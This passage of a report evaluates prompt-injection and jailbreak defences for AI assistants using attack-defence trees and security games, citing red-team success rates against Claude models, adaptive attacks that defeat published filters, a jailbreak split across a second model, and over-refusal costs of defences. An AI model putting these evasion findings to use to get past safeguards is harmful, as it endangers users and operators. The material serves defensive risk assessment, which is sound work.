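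The figure also depends on the version of the benchmark. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on what appears to be an earlier version. By September, Anthropic's report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure was 4.8%. Models change quickly too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after the system card.

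A harder test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It had 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan also ran a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the results with and without its probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The last column shows how many scenarios would have been broken if all were equally vulnerable:

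| Attacker of Fable 5.1 | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Expected if all were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | off | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Older Shade | on | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Stronger Shade | off | 56.87% | 38 | 40 |
| Stronger Shade | on | 12.80% | 36 | 40 |

How much the probes help depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against the stronger attacker, they lower the chance of success on a single try from 0.57 to 0.13. For an attacker with 200 tries, they lower it only from 0.95 to 0.90. A company that applied a report's single-try figures to a persistent attacker would greatly overestimate the defence.

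Success rates also depend on the type of task. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1 through a graphical interface, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In February, VentureBeat reported the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, with no successes in a coding environment and frequent ones in a graphical interface. The two sets of tests used different attacks and environments, but a company can't assume that a success rate from one type of task applies to another.

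Many published figures give only one point on the curve of success probability against number of tries. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of getting through on each try, at least one of 20 tries at the same request would succeed with probability 0.83. If the same 8.5% of requests always got through and the rest never did, the probability would remain 0.085. An unrefused request may also produce nothing useful, so even the single-try figure is not quite an attack success rate.

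Real attackers can rarely make 200 attempts unnoticed. Anthropic considers its coding test deliberately generous to the attacker, partly because repeated attempts would make a real attacker easier to detect. If each attempt works with probability 0.02, an attacker who makes 200 attempts without being detected succeeds at least once with probability 0.98. If each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack, the probability falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 0.17, even with no limit on attempts.

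An attacker who doesn't care which company is hit can avoid this problem by sending one mail to each of a thousand companies. The single-try rate is then right for each company's leaf, but the results may not be independent. If all the companies use the same assistant, a mail that works on one will probably work on many.

### Hours of expert work

Some tests measure how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. In a tree, finding one is a single basic action shared by many exploit paths, so the attacker spends that time only once.

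According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Anthropic reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests.

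These results don't establish that one model is safer than the other, because testers' access can differ greatly. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without some guardrails, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that testers could attack parts of the system separately. The hours testers work under such conditions are a poor estimate of the hours an outsider would need.

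Seventy-four hours is also a small sample. If experts discovered universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in that time would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of one every 25 hours. The result therefore supports a leaf cost of "probably more than 25 hours of this team's time", which a well-funded attacker could afford.

Trajectory Labs ended four sessions with a working exploit. Its testers split the task into requests that looked harmless and used a second, less capable model to supply the critical parts. Anthropic doesn't count these as successes against Fable 5.1 alone, and it expects weaker models to achieve comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the attack. But the target's owner would still want the tree to include this route, which a leaf called "jailbreak Fable 5.1" doesn't cover.

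### Attackers who study the defence

The attack-defence tree assumes that the attacker can answer a countermeasure. Many tests of defences leave that answer out, because they replay attacks that somebody wrote before the defence existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. They used people, a search program that kept rewriting its most successful attacks, and models trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero, and most failed more than 90% of the time against the new attacks. For three of them, the paper gives rates for existing attacks on the same benchmark of AI agents:

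| Defence | How it works | Existing attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and ignore instructions in it | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Attackers can succeed much more often when they know the defence. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model twice and compares its actions to detect hijacking. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full details. The 95% figure is the appropriate one for a leader-follower game, where the attacker sees the defence.

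People did better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every scenario, while the search program broke 69% of a selected subset. The participants' success rate combines the efforts of many people, as in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so it would be too high for a leaf about one person working for an afternoon. But a rate from an automated attacker alone is likely to be too low for a leaf about determined experts.

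Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They didn't measure the minimum resources an attack needs, so their success rates are little help in estimating them for X, the step in which the attacker rewords a mail to get past the filter. Some of their attackers also saw the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider could see only with access to a copy of the filter.

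In the email tree, a test with old attacks estimates how well the filter works when the attacker doesn't use X, and the adaptive test estimates how well it works when the attacker does. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Each successful attack had to get past the filter and hijack the model behind it, so these rates cover B and X together. Multiplying them by a separate value for B would count the model's resistance twice.

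A stronger attacker can also reverse the ranking of two models. The older Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. The stronger Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1. A company choosing between the models would need to decide which attacker it expects to face.

Browser agents in auto mode had a perfect result, but the attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody rewrote them to defeat auto mode. The upper limit of 2.7% therefore applies only to attacks of that kind.

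### Safeguards that fail together

Attack success fell during 2025, and developers increasingly combined safeguards so that one could stop what another missed, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Solvers usually assume that such layers fail independently, which allows them to multiply the failure rates. The Shade results offer a rough check. If the probes missed attacks regardless of which ones fooled the model, they should let through a similar share of successful attacks on every model. These are the figures for the stronger attacker, with the models' extended thinking switched on:

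| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The shares are far apart, perhaps because the few attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 are also the ones the probes miss, or perhaps because the probes work less well with that model. Either way, an analyst who measured the probes on Opus 5 and multiplied Sonnet 5's 19.47% by 0.20 would predict 3.9%, a quarter of the actual rate.

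Adding a safeguard can create a weakness. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for misuse in cyberattacks and sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through those requests, and none came through the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. Still, the safeguard against cyberattack misuse probably made hijacking easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

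The effect did not appear on the competition benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. An interaction between safeguards, like a success rate, depends on which attacks the test includes.

Stacking filters of the same kind is less promising. Nasr and colleagues could still get past several filters combined, since many successful attacks look like ordinary business instructions. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block more legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

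Combining different kinds of safeguards can make attacks less likely to succeed. Maloyan (2026) reports in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that a defence with several layers reduced the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. In another experiment, on models that grade other models' answers, an adaptive attack fooled one small model 73.8% of the time but a committee of seven different models, voting by majority, only 19.3% of the time.

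If seven models were each fooled 73.8% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be wrong 92% of the time, so independent errors can't explain the committee's success. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of models, which means a company that bought seven copies of the same weak model shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The steps of an attack can also be correlated, because some targets are easier at every step. Suppose an attack needs two steps. At half of all companies, each step works independently with probability 0.6, and at the other half neither ever works. Each step's average success probability is 0.3, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.09. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is actually half of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.18. Testing each step on a different set of companies could therefore give the correct average for both steps but, once these were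 multiplied, too low an estimate for the whole attack.

Evaluators can avoid assuming that linked steps or safeguards fail independently by testing them together and putting the joint result on the node above them, but this requires more tests. Thirty failed attacks on a mail filter, and another thirty on the person who approves messages, would support an upper limit of about 10% on the success rate against each. Multiplying these limits gives 1%, but if the same attacks defeat both safeguards, the joint rate could be as high as 10%. To support a joint limit of 1% without assuming independence, the company would need to run about 300 attacks on the two together and have them all fail.

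## Defence costs and the zero-sum assumption

A company deciding whether to buy a defence also has to count its costs, which include computing, delay, staff time, refused requests and tasks the AI system no longer completes. An attacker gains nothing from most of these costs, so counting them seems to break the zero-sum assumption.

### Refused requests and extra computing

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers monitor a model's conversations for attempts to get help with dangerous weapons, such as chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. That version also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

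Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. A very cheap probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. They compare this system with three earlier designs:

| System | Computing, relative to the earlier classifiers | Serious weaknesses found per million red-team queries | Real requests flagged |
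|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' computing, not of the model's. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new system adds about 0.8%. Refusal rates have probably fallen proportionally less than computing has. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the earlier classifiers flagged only 0.073%, and two of the designs that use more computing flagged less than the new one.

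The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic with the system running in the background. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so a service with a million requests a day would wrongly refuse at most 500. Those refusals would probably fall unevenly on users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers did.

The security benefit is much less certain than the cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries. If the new system were as vulnerable as the design in the third row, they would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one serious weakness.

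Published figures for delay and staff time are much rarer, so a company would usually have to measure these itself. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve a message and the assistant sends 400 a day, approvals take more than three hours a day.

### Lost task performance

Defences against prompt injection can stop an agent from doing its job. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested ten defences on 60 tasks such as shopping and managing code. Every task requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, for example a web page that asks it to log in before paying. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

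| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | discards material that looks like an attack | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| DRIFT | plans ahead and checks any departure from the plan | 30% | 27% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | filters out suspected instructions | 10% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
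| CaMeL | turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stops every attack here, but that alone doesn't make it a useful defence, since switching the agent off would also stop them. It had done well on AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A company whose assistant only pays known bills might therefore lose little by using CaMeL, but one whose assistant shops online would lose all of the assistant's usefulness.

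*Heads of Security* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a defence built into a model's attention mechanism. With this defence, a Llama model completed more of AgentDojo's tasks (58.5% instead of 53.7%) but far fewer of AgentDyn's (18.3% instead of 33.7%).

The AgentDyn results don't cover human approval. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their scores, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This made the comparison between defences fairer, but a company considering approval before sending (H) can't use the results to estimate its cost.

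Some defences appear to have almost no effect on a system's usefulness. *SecPO* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to resist injected instructions. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 88.9% before the training and 89.1% after it. In *LivePI* (2026), a defence with seven custom rules for sensitive resources such as crypto wallets stopped every test attack and had little effect on 123 ordinary tasks. However, the test reran existing attacks, and the rules were written for that environment. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PIGuard blocked all the standard attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% succeeded after a program adapted them. A company could therefore accept PIGuard's loss of usefulness and get much less protection than it expected.

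Task scores can also miss damage to the content an assistant handles. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, inserted sentences that a model could obey, treat as ordinary text or leave out. In one task, the model must list the universities in a document, and the inserted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the sentence answers "California", one that treats it as text adds Stanford to the list, and one that leaves it out omits Stanford.

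A training method called SecAlign reduced the share of inserted sentences that a Llama model obeyed from 52.2% to 0.7%, but raised the share it omitted from 3.5% to 29.0%. An attack success rate doesn't count omitted text as a failure, although in an email assistant the missing sentence might be a customer's request. Further training can prevent some of these omissions. When Hermon and colleagues gave a smaller SecAlign model more training, the share it omitted on an editing task outside that training fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, with no increase in hijacks.

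### Putting costs and harm on one scale

To compare refused requests with stolen documents, a company has to express both in the same unit. Hermon and colleagues do this for a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack:

```
expected cost of keeping it    =  α x (cost of a hijack)
expected cost of dropping it   =  (1 - α) x (cost of losing good text)

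drop it if   α  >  cost of losing good text
                   / (cost of losing good text + cost of a hijack)
```

The right filter setting depends on how much each kind of error costs. If losing a legitimate passage costs $10 and a hijack costs $990, the system should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translation service that loses $10 from either error should drop a passage only if it is more likely than not to be an attack.

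The prices are partly arbitrary. A wrongly refused customer may try again or may leave for good, and the company sets the price of that refusal even though the user bears much of the cost. Estimates of the harm from a leak can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and raising the cost of a hijack from $990 to $9,990 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%. Adding the costs up also assumes that enough small annoyances are as bad as one disaster, and that the company cares only about its average loss, which is true of few companies when a loss could bankrupt them.

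An evaluator can reduce the guesswork by calculating how bad a leak must be, relative to a blocked message, for a filter to be worth using. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 500 messages a year and prevents 0.1 leaks a year on average. It is worth using if one leak is at least as bad as 5,000 wrongly blocked messages. A manager may be able to judge whether that is true without putting a number on the harm of either event.

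An advanced persistent threat is a long, stealthy attack tailored to one organisation. Defending against it can mean taking machines offline or sending staff on training courses, and these costs are hard to quantify. In *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, Rass, König and Schauer (2022) also avoid prices, but by letting experts rate losses as low, medium or high. They then choose the option with the smallest chance of a high loss and consider medium losses only if there is a tie.

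This method also contains an extreme value judgement. It ranks an option with a 1.0% chance of a high loss above one with a 1.1% chance, even if the first makes a medium loss certain. When losses are numbers instead of categories, the analyst has to set a maximum loss to consider. Rass and colleagues acknowledge that changing this maximum can reverse the ranking of two options.

### How attackers' interests differ from the defender's

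In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) study games like those used to schedule airport police and air marshals, and point out that the games used in practice are not zero-sum. An attacker spends resources on the attack and may care about a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Both sides can also gain from the same change, for example when the attacker switches from a sensitive, well-guarded target to an unguarded one that the defender hardly values.

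Real attackers can also be deterred by cost. A thief who expects to spend $12,000 to gain $10,000 will not attack, but the attacker in a zero-sum game attacks whenever it can do any damage. A zero-sum game also treats the company's loss from refusing an honest user as a gain for the attacker, although a thief who wants a document doesn't benefit from that refusal.

Not all of these differences change the solution. Write L(d, a) for the company's loss when it has defences d and faces attack a, and c(d) for what the defences cost, including wrongly refused requests:

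```
company's total loss   =  L(d, a) + c(d)
attacker with costs    maximises  G(d, a) - k(a)
```

If the company moves first, c(d) is the same for every attack the attacker can choose, so it can't affect which attack does the most damage. An attacker who wants to maximise the company's total loss makes the same choice as one who wants to maximise L alone. The company can therefore add its spending to its losses and still solve a zero-sum game. Its own best choice may change, because the total now counts the expense of each defence.

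The attacker's gain G and cost k vary from one attack to another. If stealing a login costs much more than sending an email, a real attacker may choose the email even when a stolen login would do more damage.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a game in which both sides choose at once and may randomise. The defender has to distinguish attackers from honest users and incurs a penalty for false alarms. This penalty depends only on the classifier and the honest traffic, so adding it to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing which attack is best against any given classifier. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012) calls such games "almost zero-sum". False alarms still matter a great deal to the defender, whose payoff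 weights them by the ratio of honest users to attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, that ratio is 999 to 1.

Their result also requires that the attacker loses exactly as much from being caught as the defender gains, and that the attacker keeps the immediate reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues say the second condition suits malicious apps, which can earn money before an app store removes them. It doesn't suit a spam filter that removes a message before anyone reads it, and a mail filter that protects an AI assistant works in much the same way.

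The cost c(d) must also be independent of the attack, but for some defences it isn't. With the PromptGuard2 filter, GPT-4o completed 60% of AgentDyn's tasks without an attack and 21% under attack, because the filter discards a tool's entire output if it detects an injection. Someone who only wants to disrupt a company could plant text that triggers the filter. Human approval has a similar weakness, since an attacker can flood the approval queue with suspicious messages. Costs that depend on the attack belong in L(d, a), where they can change which attack is worst.

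### A bound that ignores the attacker's goals

Dritsoula and colleagues call the ordinary worst-case assumption too pessimistic. Rass and colleagues defend it because a company often has no reliable information about what an attacker wants. They fill a table A with the company's own losses, with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. The attacker's true payoffs form another table, B, which the company doesn't know. V(A) is the value of the zero-sum game on the company's losses, and V(A, B) is the company's loss at an equilibrium of the real game. Their lemma is:

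```
V(A, B)  <=  V(A)      if the company plays its zero-sum strategy
```

The proof follows from what the zero-sum strategy does. It picks the defences with probabilities p1, ..., pn that satisfy this condition for every attack j in the table:

```
p1 x loss(1, j)  +  ...  +  pn x loss(n, j)   <=   V(A)
```

The attacker must choose one of these attacks or randomise among them. The company's average loss is at most V(A) against each attack, so it is also at most V(A) against any mixture of them. This bound does not depend on Table B, and it holds whatever the attacker's goals are and even if the attacker makes mistakes.

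In Rass and colleagues' example, the company patches its machines with probability 0.875 and switches off vulnerable services with probability 0.125. If it acts daily, it switches the services off about one day in eight. The bound holds even if the attacker knows these probabilities, but not if the attacker can find out in advance which days the company will pick. The bound also requires that the loss table not underestimate any loss. Rass and colleagues based their table on the ratings of six hypothetical experts.

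The most demanding condition is that the table has a column for every attack the attacker could make. Rass and colleagues say the company can ignore the attacker's intentions but not the attacker's capabilities. The proof puts no limit on the loss from an attack that is missing from the table.

Rass and colleagues argue that their method allows for unknown attacks because it smooths the experts' ratings, which gives some probability to losses larger than any expert predicted. But the smoothing only extrapolates from opinions about known attacks, so while it may be a sensible safety margin, it can't extend the guarantee to an attack that nobody has listed.

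### One game solved both ways

Suppose the company with the email assistant has no filter and is considering approval before sending (H) and a second login factor (M). A leaked document would cost it 100, in thousands of dollars. The attacker can try one route once, after seeing which defences are in place:

| | Hostile mail | Stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the matching defence | 0.30 | 0.50 |
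| Chance of success with it | 0.05 (H) | 0.10 (M) |
| Cost to the attacker | 5 | 12 |

As before, H costs the company 9 and M costs 4. The zero-sum solution assumes that the attacker picks whichever route costs the company more. The general leader-follower solution also uses the attacker's own payoffs. Say the document is worth 20 to the attacker, who stays away if neither route is profitable:

| Defences | Spending | Worst-case total loss | Attacker's profit: mail | Attacker's profit: login | What this attacker does | Actual total loss |
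|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 1 | −2 | sends mail | 30 |
| H | 9 | 59 | −4 | −2 | stays away | 9 |
| M | 4 | 34 | 1 | −10 | sends mail | 34 |
| H and M | 13 | 23 | −4 | −10 | stays away | 13 |

The zero-sum solution is to buy both defences, which guarantees an average loss of at most 23, though the actual loss is 13. The general solution is to buy only H, for a total loss of 9. The company does not need to pay 4 for M, because this attacker would lose money by stealing a login.

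However, the general solution depends on knowing what the document is worth to the attacker. If it is worth 30 instead of 20, stealing a login is profitable, and a company with only H loses 59 on average. A company with both defences still loses only 13. By leaving out M, the company therefore saves 4 if the value is 20 but loses an extra 46 if it is 30. This is justified only if the company is at least 92% sure that the value is 20.

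Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which both methods recommend random patrols but with different probabilities. One guard protects three targets that the attacker values equally. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and gains nothing if the attacker escapes. The patrol with the best worst-case result covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which guarantees an average gain of 0.55. A defender who knows the attacker's preferences can instead cover all three almost equally, with slightly less coverage of the third. The attacker then goes to the third target, and the defender gains almost 1 on average. But if the attacker actually prefers the first target, the same patrol gains the defender only 0.33.

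Both solutions for the email assistant still assume that an attacker is present. Suppose the company pays for its defences every year but faces an attack in only one year out of ten. Even if that attacker always picks the worst route, the expected yearly totals are:

```
no defences     0.1 x 50          =   5
M               4  +  0.1 x 30    =   7
H               9  +  0.1 x 50    =  14
H and M         13 +  0.1 x 10    =  14
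```

The company's best choice is now to buy nothing, whereas the worst-case solution was to spend 13 a year. Buying M becomes worthwhile when attacks occur in more than 20% of years, and buying both becomes worthwhile above 45%.

A worst-case bound is most useful when a successful attack would be very harmful, the company knows little about who might attack, and the extra protection is cheap. It also suits attacks that cost almost nothing to repeat, because leaving out the attacker's costs hardly changes the result.

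The bound leads to overspending when attacks are rare, or when few real attackers would find the most damaging attack worthwhile, for example because it takes weeks of expert work to steal something of little value to anyone but the company. In that case the company should use the attacker's costs, but also check how far its estimates could be wrong before a defence it has left out becomes worth buying.

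## One system scored under three sets of assumptions, and how to check the score

An analyst can solve the email assistant's tree correctly three times and recommend a different purchase each time. All the numbers in this example are invented:

```
A   a hostile mail arrives                          always
B   the assistant obeys it                          0.30
F   the filter lets a reworded mail through         0.50    price  2
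H   the approver lets the message go out            0.20    price 10
C   the attacker gets in with a stolen login        0.05
M   the second login factor fails to stop this      0.10    price  3
    damage if the document gets out                              100
```

The attacker sees which defences the company has bought, then picks either the mail route or the login route. The attacker's own costs are not counted, so this is the cautious, zero-sum version of the game. The company wants to minimise the sum of its spending and the expected damage.

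### One attempt

Suppose the attacker gets a single attempt. With the filter and approval in place, a hostile mail succeeds with probability 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.03. The other rows work in the same way, and the attacker always takes the route with the higher chance:

| Defences | Spending | Mail succeeds | Login succeeds | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 30 | 30 |
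| F | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 15 | 17 |
| H | 10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 6 | **16** |
| M | 3 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 30 | 33 |
| F and H | 12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 5 | 17 |
| F and M | 5 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 15 | 20 |
| H and M | 13 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 6 | 19 |
| F, H and M | 15 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 3 | 18 |

The defender does best by buying approval alone. Adding the filter would halve the chance of success by mail, but the attacker would then switch to a stolen login. Expected damage would fall by only 1, from 6 to 5, which is less than the 2 the filter costs.

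### Ten attempts, or an approver who can be fooled

If the attacker sends ten emails, each with an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.94^10, or 0.46, against approval alone, and 1 − 0.97^10, or 0.26, against the filter and approval together. The filter now prevents about 20 in expected damage and costs 2.

Alternatively, keep the single attempt but suppose that an attacker who rewords a mail can also make the resulting message look routine to the approver. Approval then lets 60% of these messages out instead of 20%. A mail beats approval alone with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and it beats the filter and approval with probability 0.09. These are the totals for all three versions:

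| Defences | One attempt | Ten attempts by mail | One attempt, approver fooled 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 97.2 | 30 |
| F | 17 | 82.3 | **17** |
| H | **16** | 56.1 | 28 |
| M | 33 | 100.2 | 33 |
| F and H | 17 | **38.3** | 21 |
| F and M | 20 | 85.3 | 20 |
| H and M | 19 | 59.1 | 31 |
| F, H and M | 18 | 41.3 | 24 |

Each bold figure is a correct solution, in which the attacker picks the best available route and the company picks the purchase that leaves it with the lowest total. The columns differ in their assumptions about how many mails an attacker can send and how often staff approve a bad message. The company can't learn either number by solving the game more carefully.

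For a company that doesn't know which column applies, buying both the filter and approval is a sensible choice. The pair is best in only one column, but its total is never more than 4 above the best available. The total could be about 18 above the best with approval alone, and 44 with the filter alone. If both complications apply at once, the pair is again the best purchase, with a total of 73.1 against 82.3 for the filter alone.

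### How far each number can move

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. For the game with one attempt, approval alone stays the best purchase within these limits, changing one input at a time:

| Input | Value used | Approval alone is best if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant obeys a hostile mail | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Messages that approval lets out | 20% | 7% to 23% |
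| Reworded mails that the filter lets through | 50% | above 47% |
| Stolen login works | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Attempts that the second login factor fails to stop | 10% | anything |
| Price of approval | 10 | below 11 |
| Damage from a leak | 100 | 89 to 167 |
| Attempts by mail | 1 | 1 |

A second mail changes the recommendation, because the filter and approval together then cost 17.9 in total, while approval alone costs 21.6. The pair stays best up to 69 attempts. From 70 onwards, the company's best choice is to buy nothing, because if attempts are independent, the document will almost certainly get out anyway. That result is a good reason to question whether attempts are independent before cancelling the defences.

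The range for damage is also narrow, since estimates of harm can be wrong by a factor of ten. But nobody needs to test the second login factor more precisely, because no value for it would change the answer.

Red-team tests of ordinary size can't estimate B precisely enough to settle which defence to buy. If 30 of 100 test mails work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.40, and the best choice within that range could be the filter, approval or both. Narrowing the interval enough to settle the choice would take around 700 independent test attacks. That much testing may not be worthwhile, because across the whole interval a company that buys approval pays at most 2.5 more than it would if it knew B exactly.

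Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that change the best purchase. If B is 0.27 and approval lets out 22% of messages, the filter becomes the better purchase, at 15.5 against 15.9, even though both values are within the limits in the table. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing values for all the uncertain inputs together, solving the game for each draw and counting how often each purchase is best. Even if only B is uncertain, and every rate was equally likely before the test, approval is best in about 64% of draws after the 30 successes in 100 mails, the filter in 21% and the pair in 15%.

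### What to publish with the score

"Total loss 16, buy approval" would mislead a manager who saw nothing else. A fuller report might look like this:

```
recommendation    one mail per attacker:     approval
                  2 to 69 mails:             filter and approval
attacker          a stranger who sees the defences, picks one route
                  and does not write mails to fool the approver
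success           the named document reaches an outside address
ranges            B: 0.21 to 0.40, from 30 successes in 100 mails
                  all other rates: guesses
would change it   a second attempt; an approver who lets out
                  more than 23% of bad messages
left out          documents leaked through image links in chat,
                  dishonest staff, attackers who try both routes
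```

The lines about the attacker and success set out the threat model, as Chouldechova and colleagues use the term. The word "guesses" matters because a tree doesn't show whether a number was measured in a test or estimated in a meeting.

Readers can use the list of omitted attacks to judge which way the score is likely to be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model the risks of advanced AI. Some of them observed that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways that harm could happen. A lower bound can help a company compare defences, but it can't support a claim that the system is safe enough.

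### Predict, then attack

Sensitivity analysis shows how a recommendation depends on the inputs, but not whether the tree resembles the real system. To check that, the company should write down how often attacks on the whole assistant will succeed with and without each defence, then have a red team attack it in each configuration. If the team sends 200 independent test mails in each, the two views of the approver lead to these predictions:

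| Defences | Expected successes if approval lets out 20% | Expected successes if approval lets out 60% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 60 |
| F | 30 | 30 |
| H | 12 | 36 |
| F and H | 6 | 18 |

Tests without approval can't tell the two views apart, however many attacks the team runs. Running 200 attacks against the filter and approval together would separate them well. If the true success rate were 3%, the team would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 11 or more successes, but if it were 9%, the team would very likely see that many. With only 30 attacks, the expected numbers of successes would be about one and three, so the results would do little to separate the two views.

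How the test is run matters as much as its size. The red team should be free to write new emails after studying the defences. Approvers should receive the test messages as part of their normal work, because they will read more carefully if they know a test is under way. The analyst should check the tree against new attacks, because it will fit the results used to estimate its probabilities. The red team should also choose its own route at least some of the time, to test the assumption that attackers take the routes the tree predicts.

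Passing this test would confirm only part of the tree, because a red team can't establish how many real attackers there will be or how much a leaked document will cost the company.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for an attack-defence tree of an AI system. Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate the hospital assistant's scores from severity ratings and describe them as primarily a tool for ranking and comparison. Aslanyan and colleagues take the success probabilities of basic actions as given. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the advice their game produced but did not test the game's value.

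Anthropic's tests of coding agents come closer, because they measured attack success before and after adding probes as a defence. Nobody had used a tree to predict the results, but they showed how far off a prediction can be when it multiplies separately measured rates.

Risk models for AI in general have the same gap. Jackson and colleagues contrast them with models of flood risk, which analysts can check against records of past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. As a partial solution, workshop participants suggested testing components of a model, for example by comparing its estimate with a controlled trial of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, which tests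 whether a model is coherent but not whether it is correct.

A company with an email assistant can check its score more easily than someone modelling a catastrophe, because it can plant a fake confidential document, attack its own system and count how often the document leaks.

### Measuring safeguards in the attacker's time

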